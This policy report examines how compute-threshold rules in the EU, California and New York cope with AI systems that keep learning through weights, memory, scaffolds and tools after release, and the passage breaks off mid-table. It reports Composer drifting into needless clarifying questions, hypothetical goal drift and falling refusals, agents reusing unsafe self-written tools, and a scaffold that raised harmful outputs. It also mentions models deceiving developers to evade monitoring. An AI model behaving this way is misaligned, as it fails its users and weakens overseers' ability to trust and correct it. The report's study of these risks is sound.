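# Regulating AI systems that keep learning after their training compute has been assessed

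## Compute thresholds and the ways a deployed system keeps changing

Several governments use the amount of computation used to train an AI model to decide which models need close attention. Once a model passes a set threshold, its developer has additional duties, mainly to test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before anyone uses it, but a deployed system can keep changing long afterward. It can store notes about its users, rewrite its own instructions or gain new tools, and its developer can adjust its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds to an input) based on what users do. Anyone who relies on a safety assessment therefore has to ask how long it remains accurate for the system in use.

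### What a compute threshold measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) liken the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled.

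For language models a simple estimate does most of the work:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. As a token passes through the model, each weight is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, it counts only the weights in use.

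Leading models are trained on around 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much data would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 FLOP × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens), just below the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 112 billion parameters trained on the same data would be just above it.

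EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold carries "systemic risk". Its provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Pistillo and colleagues want lawmakers to treat a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", using it to choose which models to test. Their case rests largely on cost and timing. A developer can calculate the figure from its plans before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. Regulators could check the figure afterwards, since cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Large training runs are also expensive (one estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra runs from $70 million to $290 million), so the rule mostly leaves universities and small companies alone. Capability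 tests are also imperfect, because scores change with small differences in the wording of a prompt and rise if the test questions have leaked into the training data.

Pistillo and colleagues concede that compute tracks capability only loosely. They acknowledge that fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, can add a lot of capability with very little compute, and that official counts often leave it out. They also accept that specialised biology models may be dangerous even if they are trained with little compute.

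A compute threshold can still serve as a filter despite these problems, provided that something else catches the models it misses. Caputo doubts that much will. The European Commission can individually designate models below the threshold, but it has limited staff and the category of "general-purpose model" has no clear boundary, so he expects the threshold to be the cutoff in practice. He was writing in January 2025 with "reasoning" models in mind, which reach better answers by computing for longer when used. His concern also applies to models that keep improving through learning after release, because they too gain capability outside the training run that the threshold was designed to measure.

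### Why assessments assume frozen weights

Most assessments assume that the developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, in that order. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) focuses on the freezing step, which is easy to overlook. Once the weights are frozen, nothing a user types can change them. The deployed model is therefore the one that evaluators tested, and their findings still apply until the provider replaces it.

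Providers replace a deployed model in discrete steps: they collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November 2026 and began rolling out a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Each version has a name and a starting date, so one can ask whether it was tested. A discrete release also gives the provider a chance to hold back, as OpenAI did earlier when it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

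The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies disclose little about how often they update the model behind a product name. Outsiders therefore can't fully verify how a deployed system has changed.

### Where a system can store what it learns

Continual learning here means any lasting change in a system from its experience in deployment, whether in its weights, memory, instructions or tools. The Oxford group uses the term only for changes to weights, and so in effect does Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses the wider sense and tests whether real usage makes a lasting difference to how the system behaves. The wider sense is more useful to somebody answerable for an assessment, because a system that has become unsafe through its notes is just as unsafe as one that has become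 unsafe through its weights. The narrower sense does reflect a real difference in repair, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

| Place | What can change there | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text in front of the model during a session: instructions, conversation, documents | Until the session ends, which may take a long time |
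| Persistent memory | Information outside the weights that a system carries from one session to later ones, such as a user's preferences or notes on past work | Until someone, or the system, deletes or rewrites it |
| Scaffold | The program around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools | Until the next edit, by a person or by the system |
| Tools | Software the model can call, such as a search engine or a program that runs code | Until someone removes or replaces the tool |
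| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Until further training overwrites them |

The rows overlap. Context on its own is temporary, but when a long task fills the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), the model writes a summary for itself and continues from it. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats such summaries as functionally the same as memories.

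The weights row also needs a qualification, because some of a system's weights can change while others stay frozen. Developers can add an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, on top of a frozen model. In Google's experimental Titans architecture, which Transformer describes, a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the large core model stays the same. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the large model's weights are frozen even though the product is still changing. To know what the evaluators tested, an assessor needs a snapshot, meaning the exact state of the weights, memory, scaffold and tools at one moment.

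Changes in a system's behaviour can be classified by where they occur in the system and, separately, by whether they affect its capabilities or its dispositions. A capability is something the system can do when it tries, while a disposition is something it tends to do, including the goals it tends to pursue. The Oxford group illustrates both with an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot gets better at exploiting software flaws by learning from conversations with security researchers, which is a gain in capability. It also learns that users who object to a refusal mostly have honest reasons, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. This second change is in its disposition and may involve no new skill.

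Goal drift occurs when a system's behaviour gradually moves away from the goal it was given or trained to pursue. For example, a customer-service agent told to resolve complaints might spend months keeping notes on which replies end a conversation fastest, and come to prioritise ending conversations over resolving complaints.

CodeBot is hypothetical, and the Oxford group does not measure how fast such changes happen, but at least one shift of this kind has been documented in a real product. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on user feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer began asking clarifying questions when it should have attempted risky edits, because the training signal did not penalise code it had never written. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the signal. No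 compute figure would have indicated this change. The argument for thresholds relies on the correlation between compute and capability, and does not address how a model is disposed to behave.

### Missing coverage and outdated assessment

Learning after release can defeat a compute-based rule in two ways. First, a model below the threshold can become dangerous in use without ever triggering a duty to assess it. Second, a model above the threshold can change so much after evaluators test it that their results no longer describe it, even though the rule still covers it.

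Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a 2026 opinion column, raises compute thresholds and changes after deployment within a few sentences of each other, but the two issues need separate remedies. Lowering the threshold brings more models under the law but doesn't update old test results. Requiring a new test every three months keeps results current, but only for models the law already covers.

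Learning in use will probably not push most small models over a compute threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model above was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would need another 10²⁴ to reach the EU threshold. By the same estimate, that is about 1.7 trillion tokens of further training, even if the law counted every operation. Training on a billion tokens of user conversations would add 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the original total. Changes to memory, scaffold or tools involve no training of the model and need not add anything to the total.

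Can so little extra training matter? In some experiments it has mattered a great deal:

- The Mint column recounts work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a one-billion-parameter model that had solved none of a set of test puzzles solved over 70% of them after training on notes that it had generated itself.
- In a later MIT experiment, covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small model. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test went from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra's own training compute appears nowhere in the small model's count.

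Both experiments tested small models on narrow tasks, and neither shows a model acquiring an ability that could kill people. Mint also claims that a law firm's continually trained model could become exceptional at finding loopholes for criminals, or a hospital's at identifying undetectable ways to kill, but these are predictions with no actual case to support them. The experiments do support the weaker claim that a model's score can rise a long way while its training compute barely increases, which is still a problem for the rule. The rule can also miss models that do not keep learning, since specialised biology models can already pose risks at low compute. Continual learning adds the risk that a model might appear harmless on any test at release and become dangerous later, without a new training run large enough to draw attention.

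For models above the compute threshold, the difficulty is that evaluations go out of date. If evaluators test whether a frozen model can give meaningful help with a biological weapon, their answer holds until the next version. For a model that keeps learning, the Oxford group writes that the evaluation has a "half-life". Nobody has estimated it, and a single figure for all systems seems unlikely, since the rate must depend on how much a system learns and from whom.

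### How things stand in late 2026

Memory features are common. When Anthropic's Claude appears to remember a user, it is using chat information stored in a separate database, not in its weights. *When Memories Get Good* adds that newer models use such memories more successfully, so this kind of learning gets stronger with every model generation even if nobody finds a safe way to update weights.

But in January 2026 both the Oxford group and Transformer described the weights themselves as frozen in deployed frontier models, and the Oxford author thought continual learning at that scale was still "pretty far" off. Mint's column, later in the year, describes the same situation.

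Transformer's explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old knowledge when a network trains on new material, which researchers first observed more than 35 years ago. Mint's columnist guesses that safety concerns hold the companies back. There is far more evidence for forgetting, but the two explanations partly overlap, because a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else and can be forgotten too.

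Some people in the industry expected progress on continual learning in 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. No general-purpose frontier model released by late November 2026 has been publicly reported to update its weights from ordinary use, and OpenAI's November releases were conventional new versions. This is decent evidence that no such model has been released, but it isn't proof, because providers disclose so little.

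One possible counter-example rests on weak evidence. In February 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Grok 4.2 would improve weekly from real-world use and user feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post. The post does not describe the mechanism, and a weekly schedule is equally consistent with ordinary retraining.

Cursor's Composer is the serious exception, though it is a specialist coding model. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through its own test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor therefore still tests each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) before deploying it, but an outside evaluator who needed a month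 to finish a report could see as many as 144 checkpoints produced in that time.

Composer is also a large, capable model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 ranks third on an index of coding agents from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under a third of the EU threshold. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and has not disclosed what data it added, so outsiders can't calculate the total training compute.

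Laboratory work has gone further than products have. In a preprint of 16 November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

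Retraining ordinary models from use is becoming a service that companies can buy. Inc. Russia reports that customers of Trajectory, an 18-person start-up valued at $300 million, connect an open model to their working applications and let the platform retrain it automatically on feedback about its performance. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models contract analysis and business valuation. Trajectory's founders stress that people keep control of the training. If weight updates from use spread this way, they will appear first in many separately retrained models, each held by a different customer, and a regulator watching only the few largest developers would miss most of these models.

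## What the legal compute counts include after release

When a developer keeps training a model after release, the extra computation counts toward the model's legal total in California and New York, and very probably in the European Union. Memories, instructions and tools add nothing to the total in any of the three. Extra training by a customer usually does not count.

### The EU's cumulative count

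Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and a provider that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

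The EU amended much of the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), current to 30 July, shows no change to the figure or wording in Article 51. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation.

Article 51 does not define "cumulative". Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, comes closest. It includes in the total the compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment", with pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Read alone, the phrase "prior to deployment" could exclude all compute used for learning after deployment.

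The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by contrast, suggest that training after release counts. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run to the end of its use, including any development by the provider after the model goes on the market. It tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the total has passed or will pass 10²⁵. This instruction would make little sense if training after release didn't count. The Commission also wants providers to include any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights.

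A provider could still rely on the recital, but the argument looks weak because the recital's list only gives examples. A company like Cursor also trains each new checkpoint before deploying it, so even frequent updates happen "prior to deployment" in a sense. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026.

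In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, which could matter a great deal for learning in use. Before the Commission wrote its guidelines, Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never offer it in Europe, and instead sell a student that stays below. A provider might similarly let an unreleased teacher learn from user data, then distill the results into its product. The student's total would include the compute used to generate its private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Harned notes that the Commission could still classify such a student by its capabilities.

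Memory falls outside the count for a different reason. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface, and the threshold applies to the model. Memory stores, scaffolds and tools are parts of the system. Writing a note to memory uses computation but doesn't change the model's weights.

A system can also improve by consulting other models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available language models build on each other's answers. Together the models beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a benchmark called AlpacaEval 2.0, though each was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission adds up the compute of models whose weights a developer merges, but these models only exchanged text, so that rule doesn't cover them.

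The European Commission tells companies in a list of answers that an AI system's evolution "in principle" has no legal implications outside the "high-risk" category, which has its own rules for systems that keep learning. The Commission has more freedom when it designates a model individually, and it names autonomy and tool use as factors that could decide such a case.

### When a customer trains the model

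A fork is a copy of a system that has diverged from other copies through what it learned from one user or organisation. If a customer does the training, the Commission calls that customer a "downstream modifier" and treats it as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this test never applies to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

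Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for the same model, a third of the compute means about a third as many tokens. The model from the previous section has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A customer would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before becoming a provider.

For customers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally regards language models above 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose. The example model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just too little for the systemic-risk presumption. Oddly, a customer who knows this figure can add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reaching the limit, while one who doesn't can add only 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a ninetieth as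 much.

The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The rationale is that a model modified with so much compute will probably change significantly. This is plausible, but modifications that use much less compute may also change a model, as the MIT experiments on small models suggest.

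The rule also fits continual learning badly, because the Commission had a single modification in mind. Cursor is a downstream modifier because it built Composer 2.5 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Suppose Cursor trains on 10 billion tokens from users each day, or about two billion in each five-hour cycle. With 32 billion active parameters, that takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. If Kimi K2.5's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold of a third of the original compute is about 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cursor would reach in roughly 500 days. But if each five-hour update is a separate modification, Cursor would never reach it. The Commission doesn't explain whether to add the updates together or count each one separately.

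It can also be unclear who the modifier is, because many customers fine-tune a model on the original provider's servers and never hold the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor here. If the provider counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning compute is added to the provider's own cumulative total, and the one-third rule does not apply.

### California and New York

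California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the results of what it tries, is the method Cursor uses to learn from its users.

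The California definition has no equivalent of the EU text's "prior to deployment", so it more clearly counts training after release. But it has no list of inclusions and exclusions like the Commission's, so its details are less clear.

New York copied this definition almost word for word. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate has the same phrase about subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act originally applied to models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, and to some models distilled from them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers then removed the cost test and the distillation rule. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

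The original version included a distillation rule, since removed, that covered a student model because of its teacher if the student's own compute had cost more than $5 million, even if that compute was far below 10²⁶ operations. A student model is now covered only if its own compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

Customers who train someone else's model are probably outside both state laws. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and a firm that fine-tunes another company's model has used only a tiny fraction of that. The definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run", which could be read to mean that the firm inherits the original developer's total. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, because it would make a small law firm a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. Davis Wright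 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are outside the New York law, but it does not mention companies whose applications retrain those models.

The table shows the likely treatment of different kinds of computation. Several entries for the two states are interpretations of short definitions, and no court or regulator has yet confirmed these interpretations.

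| Computation | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's weight updates after release | Very probably counts | Counts |
| Generating private data to train on | Counts, even for data that the provider discards | Probably counts when it is a step in reinforcement learning |
| Merging several models' weights | The training compute of all of them counts | Unclear |
| A customer's weight updates | Matters only above one third of the original compute | Counts only towards the customer's own total |
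| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Unclear |
| Safety tests | Does not count | Does not count |
| Writing memories, changing instructions or adding tools | Does not count | Does not count |

### How long learning in use takes to add up

Suppose a model has 100 billion (10¹¹) active parameters and keeps learning from the text of its users' sessions. Training on one token takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP by the usual estimate. The compute this adds to the model's total depends on how many users' data train the same weights.

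| | One firm's fork | A popular specialist product | A large provider pooling its users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens learned from per day | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| FLOP per day | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Time to add 10²⁵ FLOP | About 4,600 years | About 4.6 years | About 17 days |
| Time to add 10²⁶ FLOP | About 46,000 years | About 46 years | About 167 days |

The calculation assumes that the developer trains on each token once and updates all the active weights. Three passes over the same data would triple the compute. Training a small adapter on top of frozen weights would cut it by about a third, because the developer would not need to calculate how the frozen weights should change. The times count only the compute added after release, starting from zero.

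The time a model takes to reach a threshold also depends on the compute it has already used. The example model starts at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its provider pooled 10¹² tokens a day, the model would pass the EU threshold in less than two days and the American one in about five months. The cumulative count can therefore register learning after release, provided the learning is concentrated in one place.

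At 10¹² tokens a day, the provider gets through the equivalent of a leading model's entire training data every 15 days. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, once estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP of training costs $7–10 million (quoted by Harned). At that price, though hardware has changed since, the provider would spend about half a million dollars a day on learning from its users. A company that can afford this probably already has a model above the threshold. Learning in use could then take that model from 3 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP without changing its legal status, because there is no higher threshold to cross.

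The count would be most informative for companies in the middle column, which might start below the threshold and cross it after several years. Cursor is probably in this range, but its model has fewer active parameters, so it would need about 14 years to add 10²⁵ FLOP at 10 billion tokens a day.

A single firm's fork uses too little compute to reach the legal limits in practice. At Clark's price, its learning costs around five dollars a day. At that rate, it would take about 1,400 years to reach the one-third limit for modifiers, or 15 years to reach the lower limit that applies if the firm doesn't know the original compute.

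### Data generated for reinforcement learning

These figures apply when the text to learn from already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to produce it. For each problem, the model might write ten attempts, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model on the best one.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the model generates *k* tokens for every token it trains on, then:

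compute per trained token ≈ active parameters × (6 + 2*k*)

Generating one token for each token trained on raises the multiplier from 6 to 8. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, the multiplier rises to 26, more than four times the original. At that rate, the large provider would add 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days instead of 17, and 10²⁶ in about 38 days instead of 167. One firm's fork would still need more than a thousand years to add 10²⁵ FLOP.

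The EU's count includes the compute used to generate samples that are then discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

The rules are less clear when the training data come from ordinary use. Suppose a coding assistant writes code for a paying customer, the customer accepts or rejects it, and the developer later trains on the result. The model's output is now private training data, so the Commission's rule on synthetic data seems to apply. But the assistant wrote the code to serve the customer, and recital 111 is about activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". If the rule does apply, a provider that trains on a small share of its users' sessions might have to count the computation behind all the others as discarded samples. Two providers with identical models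 could then report very different totals because they interpreted the rule differently.

### Would a different count work?

California's legislators knew the definition might go out of date. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These are sensible standards for any change to the definition.

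Lowering the threshold would bring in more base models, the models from which forks start. But the threshold would have to be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for one firm's fork to reach it within a year through the compute it adds. The Commission looked at eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters, and the smallest total was 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, over thirty times that threshold. At Clark's price, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP costs around $2,000. A threshold that low would cover many students and small businesses, and the main argument for using a compute threshold is that it exempts them.

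Lowering the one-third limit for modifiers has the same drawback. If the limit were 1% of the original compute, the fork in the example would still take 41 years to reach it. At 0.01%, it would take 150 days, but anyone who fine-tuned the model once on 1.5 billion tokens would also become a provider.

**Counting inference**, the computation a model uses to answer its users, would mostly measure popularity, though it has some appeal because a system needs inference to write memories and to reason for longer. A frozen version of the example model that handled 10¹² tokens a day would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days without learning anything. One firm's fork would need almost 14,000 years to pass it, about three times as long as with training compute. Developers also couldn't tell in advance whether the law would cover them, because that would depend on how many people used the product. Caputo's worry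 about reasoning models concerns the computation behind each answer, which a running total across all users doesn't measure.

**Counting each fork separately** fits the problem better, since each fork is a different system, but it would produce almost no information. After a year of learning, the example fork's total would have grown by about 0.02%, while the Commission asks providers to report compute to two significant figures and accepts an error of 30% either way. A provider with a thousand forks could file a thousand reports with the same number, even if some forks had become dangerous and others had not changed.

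The provider could instead add up the compute used by all the forks. With 100,000 customers at 10⁷ tokens a day each, the forks process 10¹² tokens a day, the same as the large provider above, and their combined compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 17 days. But no single set of weights has learned from all that data, so the sum overstates how much any one fork could have learned. The sum would be a fair measure if the provider regularly merged the forks back into one model, and in that case the Commission's rule on merged weights already requires adding their compute.

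All three repairs still rely on the assumption that a large change in a model requires a lot of compute. That assumption holds reasonably well for building a model from scratch, but it is much less reliable for changing an existing model and fails completely for changes made through memory.

### The case for leaving the count alone

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that nobody designed the count to detect changes in a model's dispositions. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and doesn't claim that it tracks goals or honesty. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want to use it as a filter, followed by testing. If a model becomes more willing to deceive people after a month of learning from them, the safety assessment should detect the change, not the FLOP total.

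The laws are consistent with this view. In California, the threshold determines who has duties, and some of those duties concern dispositions. The "catastrophic risks" that large developers must address include a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks continuously, even if a model's compute total has barely changed.

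This is a good answer for models above the threshold, and it extends to some of their forks. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications when it assesses its model.

It is less convincing for models below the threshold, where the count determines whether anyone has to do an assessment at all. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes it as "a very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. In Europe, the Commission can fill part of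 this gap by designating individual models, but somebody first has to notice that a model has changed.

Defenders could add, probably rightly for most dangers, that one firm's fork has too few users to do much harm on a national scale. An exception would be a fork that could help someone build a biological weapon. Forks also may not change independently. Thousands of copies of the same model, learning from similar customers with similar complaints, might all become less willing to refuse requests at about the same time. Each would have few users and negligible added compute, but their combined effect could be as large as a change to a single, widely used model.

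## How memory and accumulated context change behaviour

A memory system changes a model's behaviour by changing its input. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, describes a model as P_θ(*d* | *c*), the probability of each possible output *d* given the weights θ and the context *c*, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Training sets θ, while memory alters *c*. Qiu budgets for the two separately, much as the legal compute counts leave memory out of the total. But the output depends on both, so a system's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

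### From a conversation to the next prompt

Consider a customer-service agent with instructions to resolve complaints. A customer complains about a late parcel, the agent offers a refund, and the customer leaves a top rating. A typical memory system handles this episode in four steps:

1. A language model, often the agent's own, reads the session and writes down what seems worth keeping, such as "customer was happy after a refund".
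2. From time to time, the model merges and shortens its notes. After several similar sessions, the store might hold a single line: "refunds make customers happy".
3. When a new customer writes in, the system searches the store for notes that resemble the new message. It usually converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the notes with the closest numbers.
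4. The scaffold pastes those notes into the prompt, next to the agent's instructions and the new customer's message.

Even if the new customer only wants to know where a parcel is, the agent may offer a refund because the prompt now contains a line in favour of refunds.

Information can get lost or distorted when a system stores it as memory. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman planned to build an academy, but the stored memory recorded that she "is actively building" it. It also recorded the general support of the people around her as support for that particular project. When a system repeatedly extracted and consolidated its memories, it became much more likely to be wrong about dates and about whether something was planned, uncertain or had already happened.

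The same study gave models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families either a correct or a distorted memory and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The distorted memory raised the failure rate by 93.0, 83.8 and 92.2 percentage points respectively. Removing the memory raised it by 99.5, 92.8 and 94.9 points on questions that needed the information. The models did almost as badly with a distorted memory as with none, so they must mostly have treated the distorted memory as correct.

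*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to track such distortion automatically:

drift at time *T* = distance between E(*M*_T) and E(*K*_true)

Here *M*_T is the memory at time *T*, *K*_true is a reliable record of what happened, and E converts each into an embedding. The distance between the embeddings is only a proxy, because similar phrases such as "plans to build an academy" and "is building an academy" may have similar embeddings, even though an adviser would treat the two women very differently.

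Accurate memories can also cause problems. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) studies users with no harmful intent, whose stored memories are true and come from ordinary conversations. A similarity search can still retrieve a memory that should not influence the task, and agents often lack a reliable way to ignore it. This affects what agents do as well as what they write. Agents already made a fair number of mistakes when calling tools without memory, and their failure rate rose substantially with memory because personal details influenced the values they filled in.

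Memories also go out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, cites a benchmark in which the world changes in a series of updates. On average, agents kept their memories in line with these changes well under 40% of the time.

### Instructions, skills and tools that an agent writes for itself

Some agents also keep files of instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, which can hold lessons from earlier work. Separate skill files describe how to do particular tasks. An ordinary memory enters the prompt only when a search finds it, but an instruction file may be included in every session, so one bad edit to it can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

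An agent can save a procedure that worked and keep reusing it without testing it again, even after the environment or the goal has changed. *Always-On Agents* calls this "skill shadowing". An agent can also save a clumsy workaround and never look for anything better.

The effects of editing an AI agent may persist after the edit is undone. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent built up 50 memories while working under an edited description of itself. The researchers then restored the original description but kept the memories. About 98% of the drift, measured by changes in wording, remained for both models tested, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The memories probably carried the change forward.

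There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, adding the memories had barely increased the drift, from 0.774 with the edit alone to 0.829 with both for GPT-4o mini, and from 0.732 to 0.754 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It's odd, then, that the memories should preserve so much of it. Second, the measure also counts harmless rewording, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the agent's dispositions had changed. The experiment is a good reason to check an agent's memories after restoring its instructions, but weak evidence of how strongly those memories affect the agent.

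Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when agents save tools they wrote themselves. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". In each of 25 cases, an agent first had a harmless task, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and then a similar but riskier one, such as unpacking an archive containing a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check. The 65.5% figure doesn't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from reusing tools, since an agent that wrote a new tool each time might make the same mistakes.

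Their test of an automatically revised scaffold has a clearer comparison. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds adjusting the steps around a fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B, to raise its score on coding problems. The best version used a seemingly harmless method, which was to generate three answers and choose one. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

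### Private and shared memory, text and activations

The risk from a bad memory depends on how many agents read it and whether people can read it too. Most of the systems described so far store text, but a system can also store activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads, and load them later without rereading the text.

| | Private to one user or agent | Shared by many agents |
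|---|---|---|
| Text | A bad entry affects one fork, and an operator can search for it | A bad entry can affect every agent that retrieves it, but an operator can still search for it |
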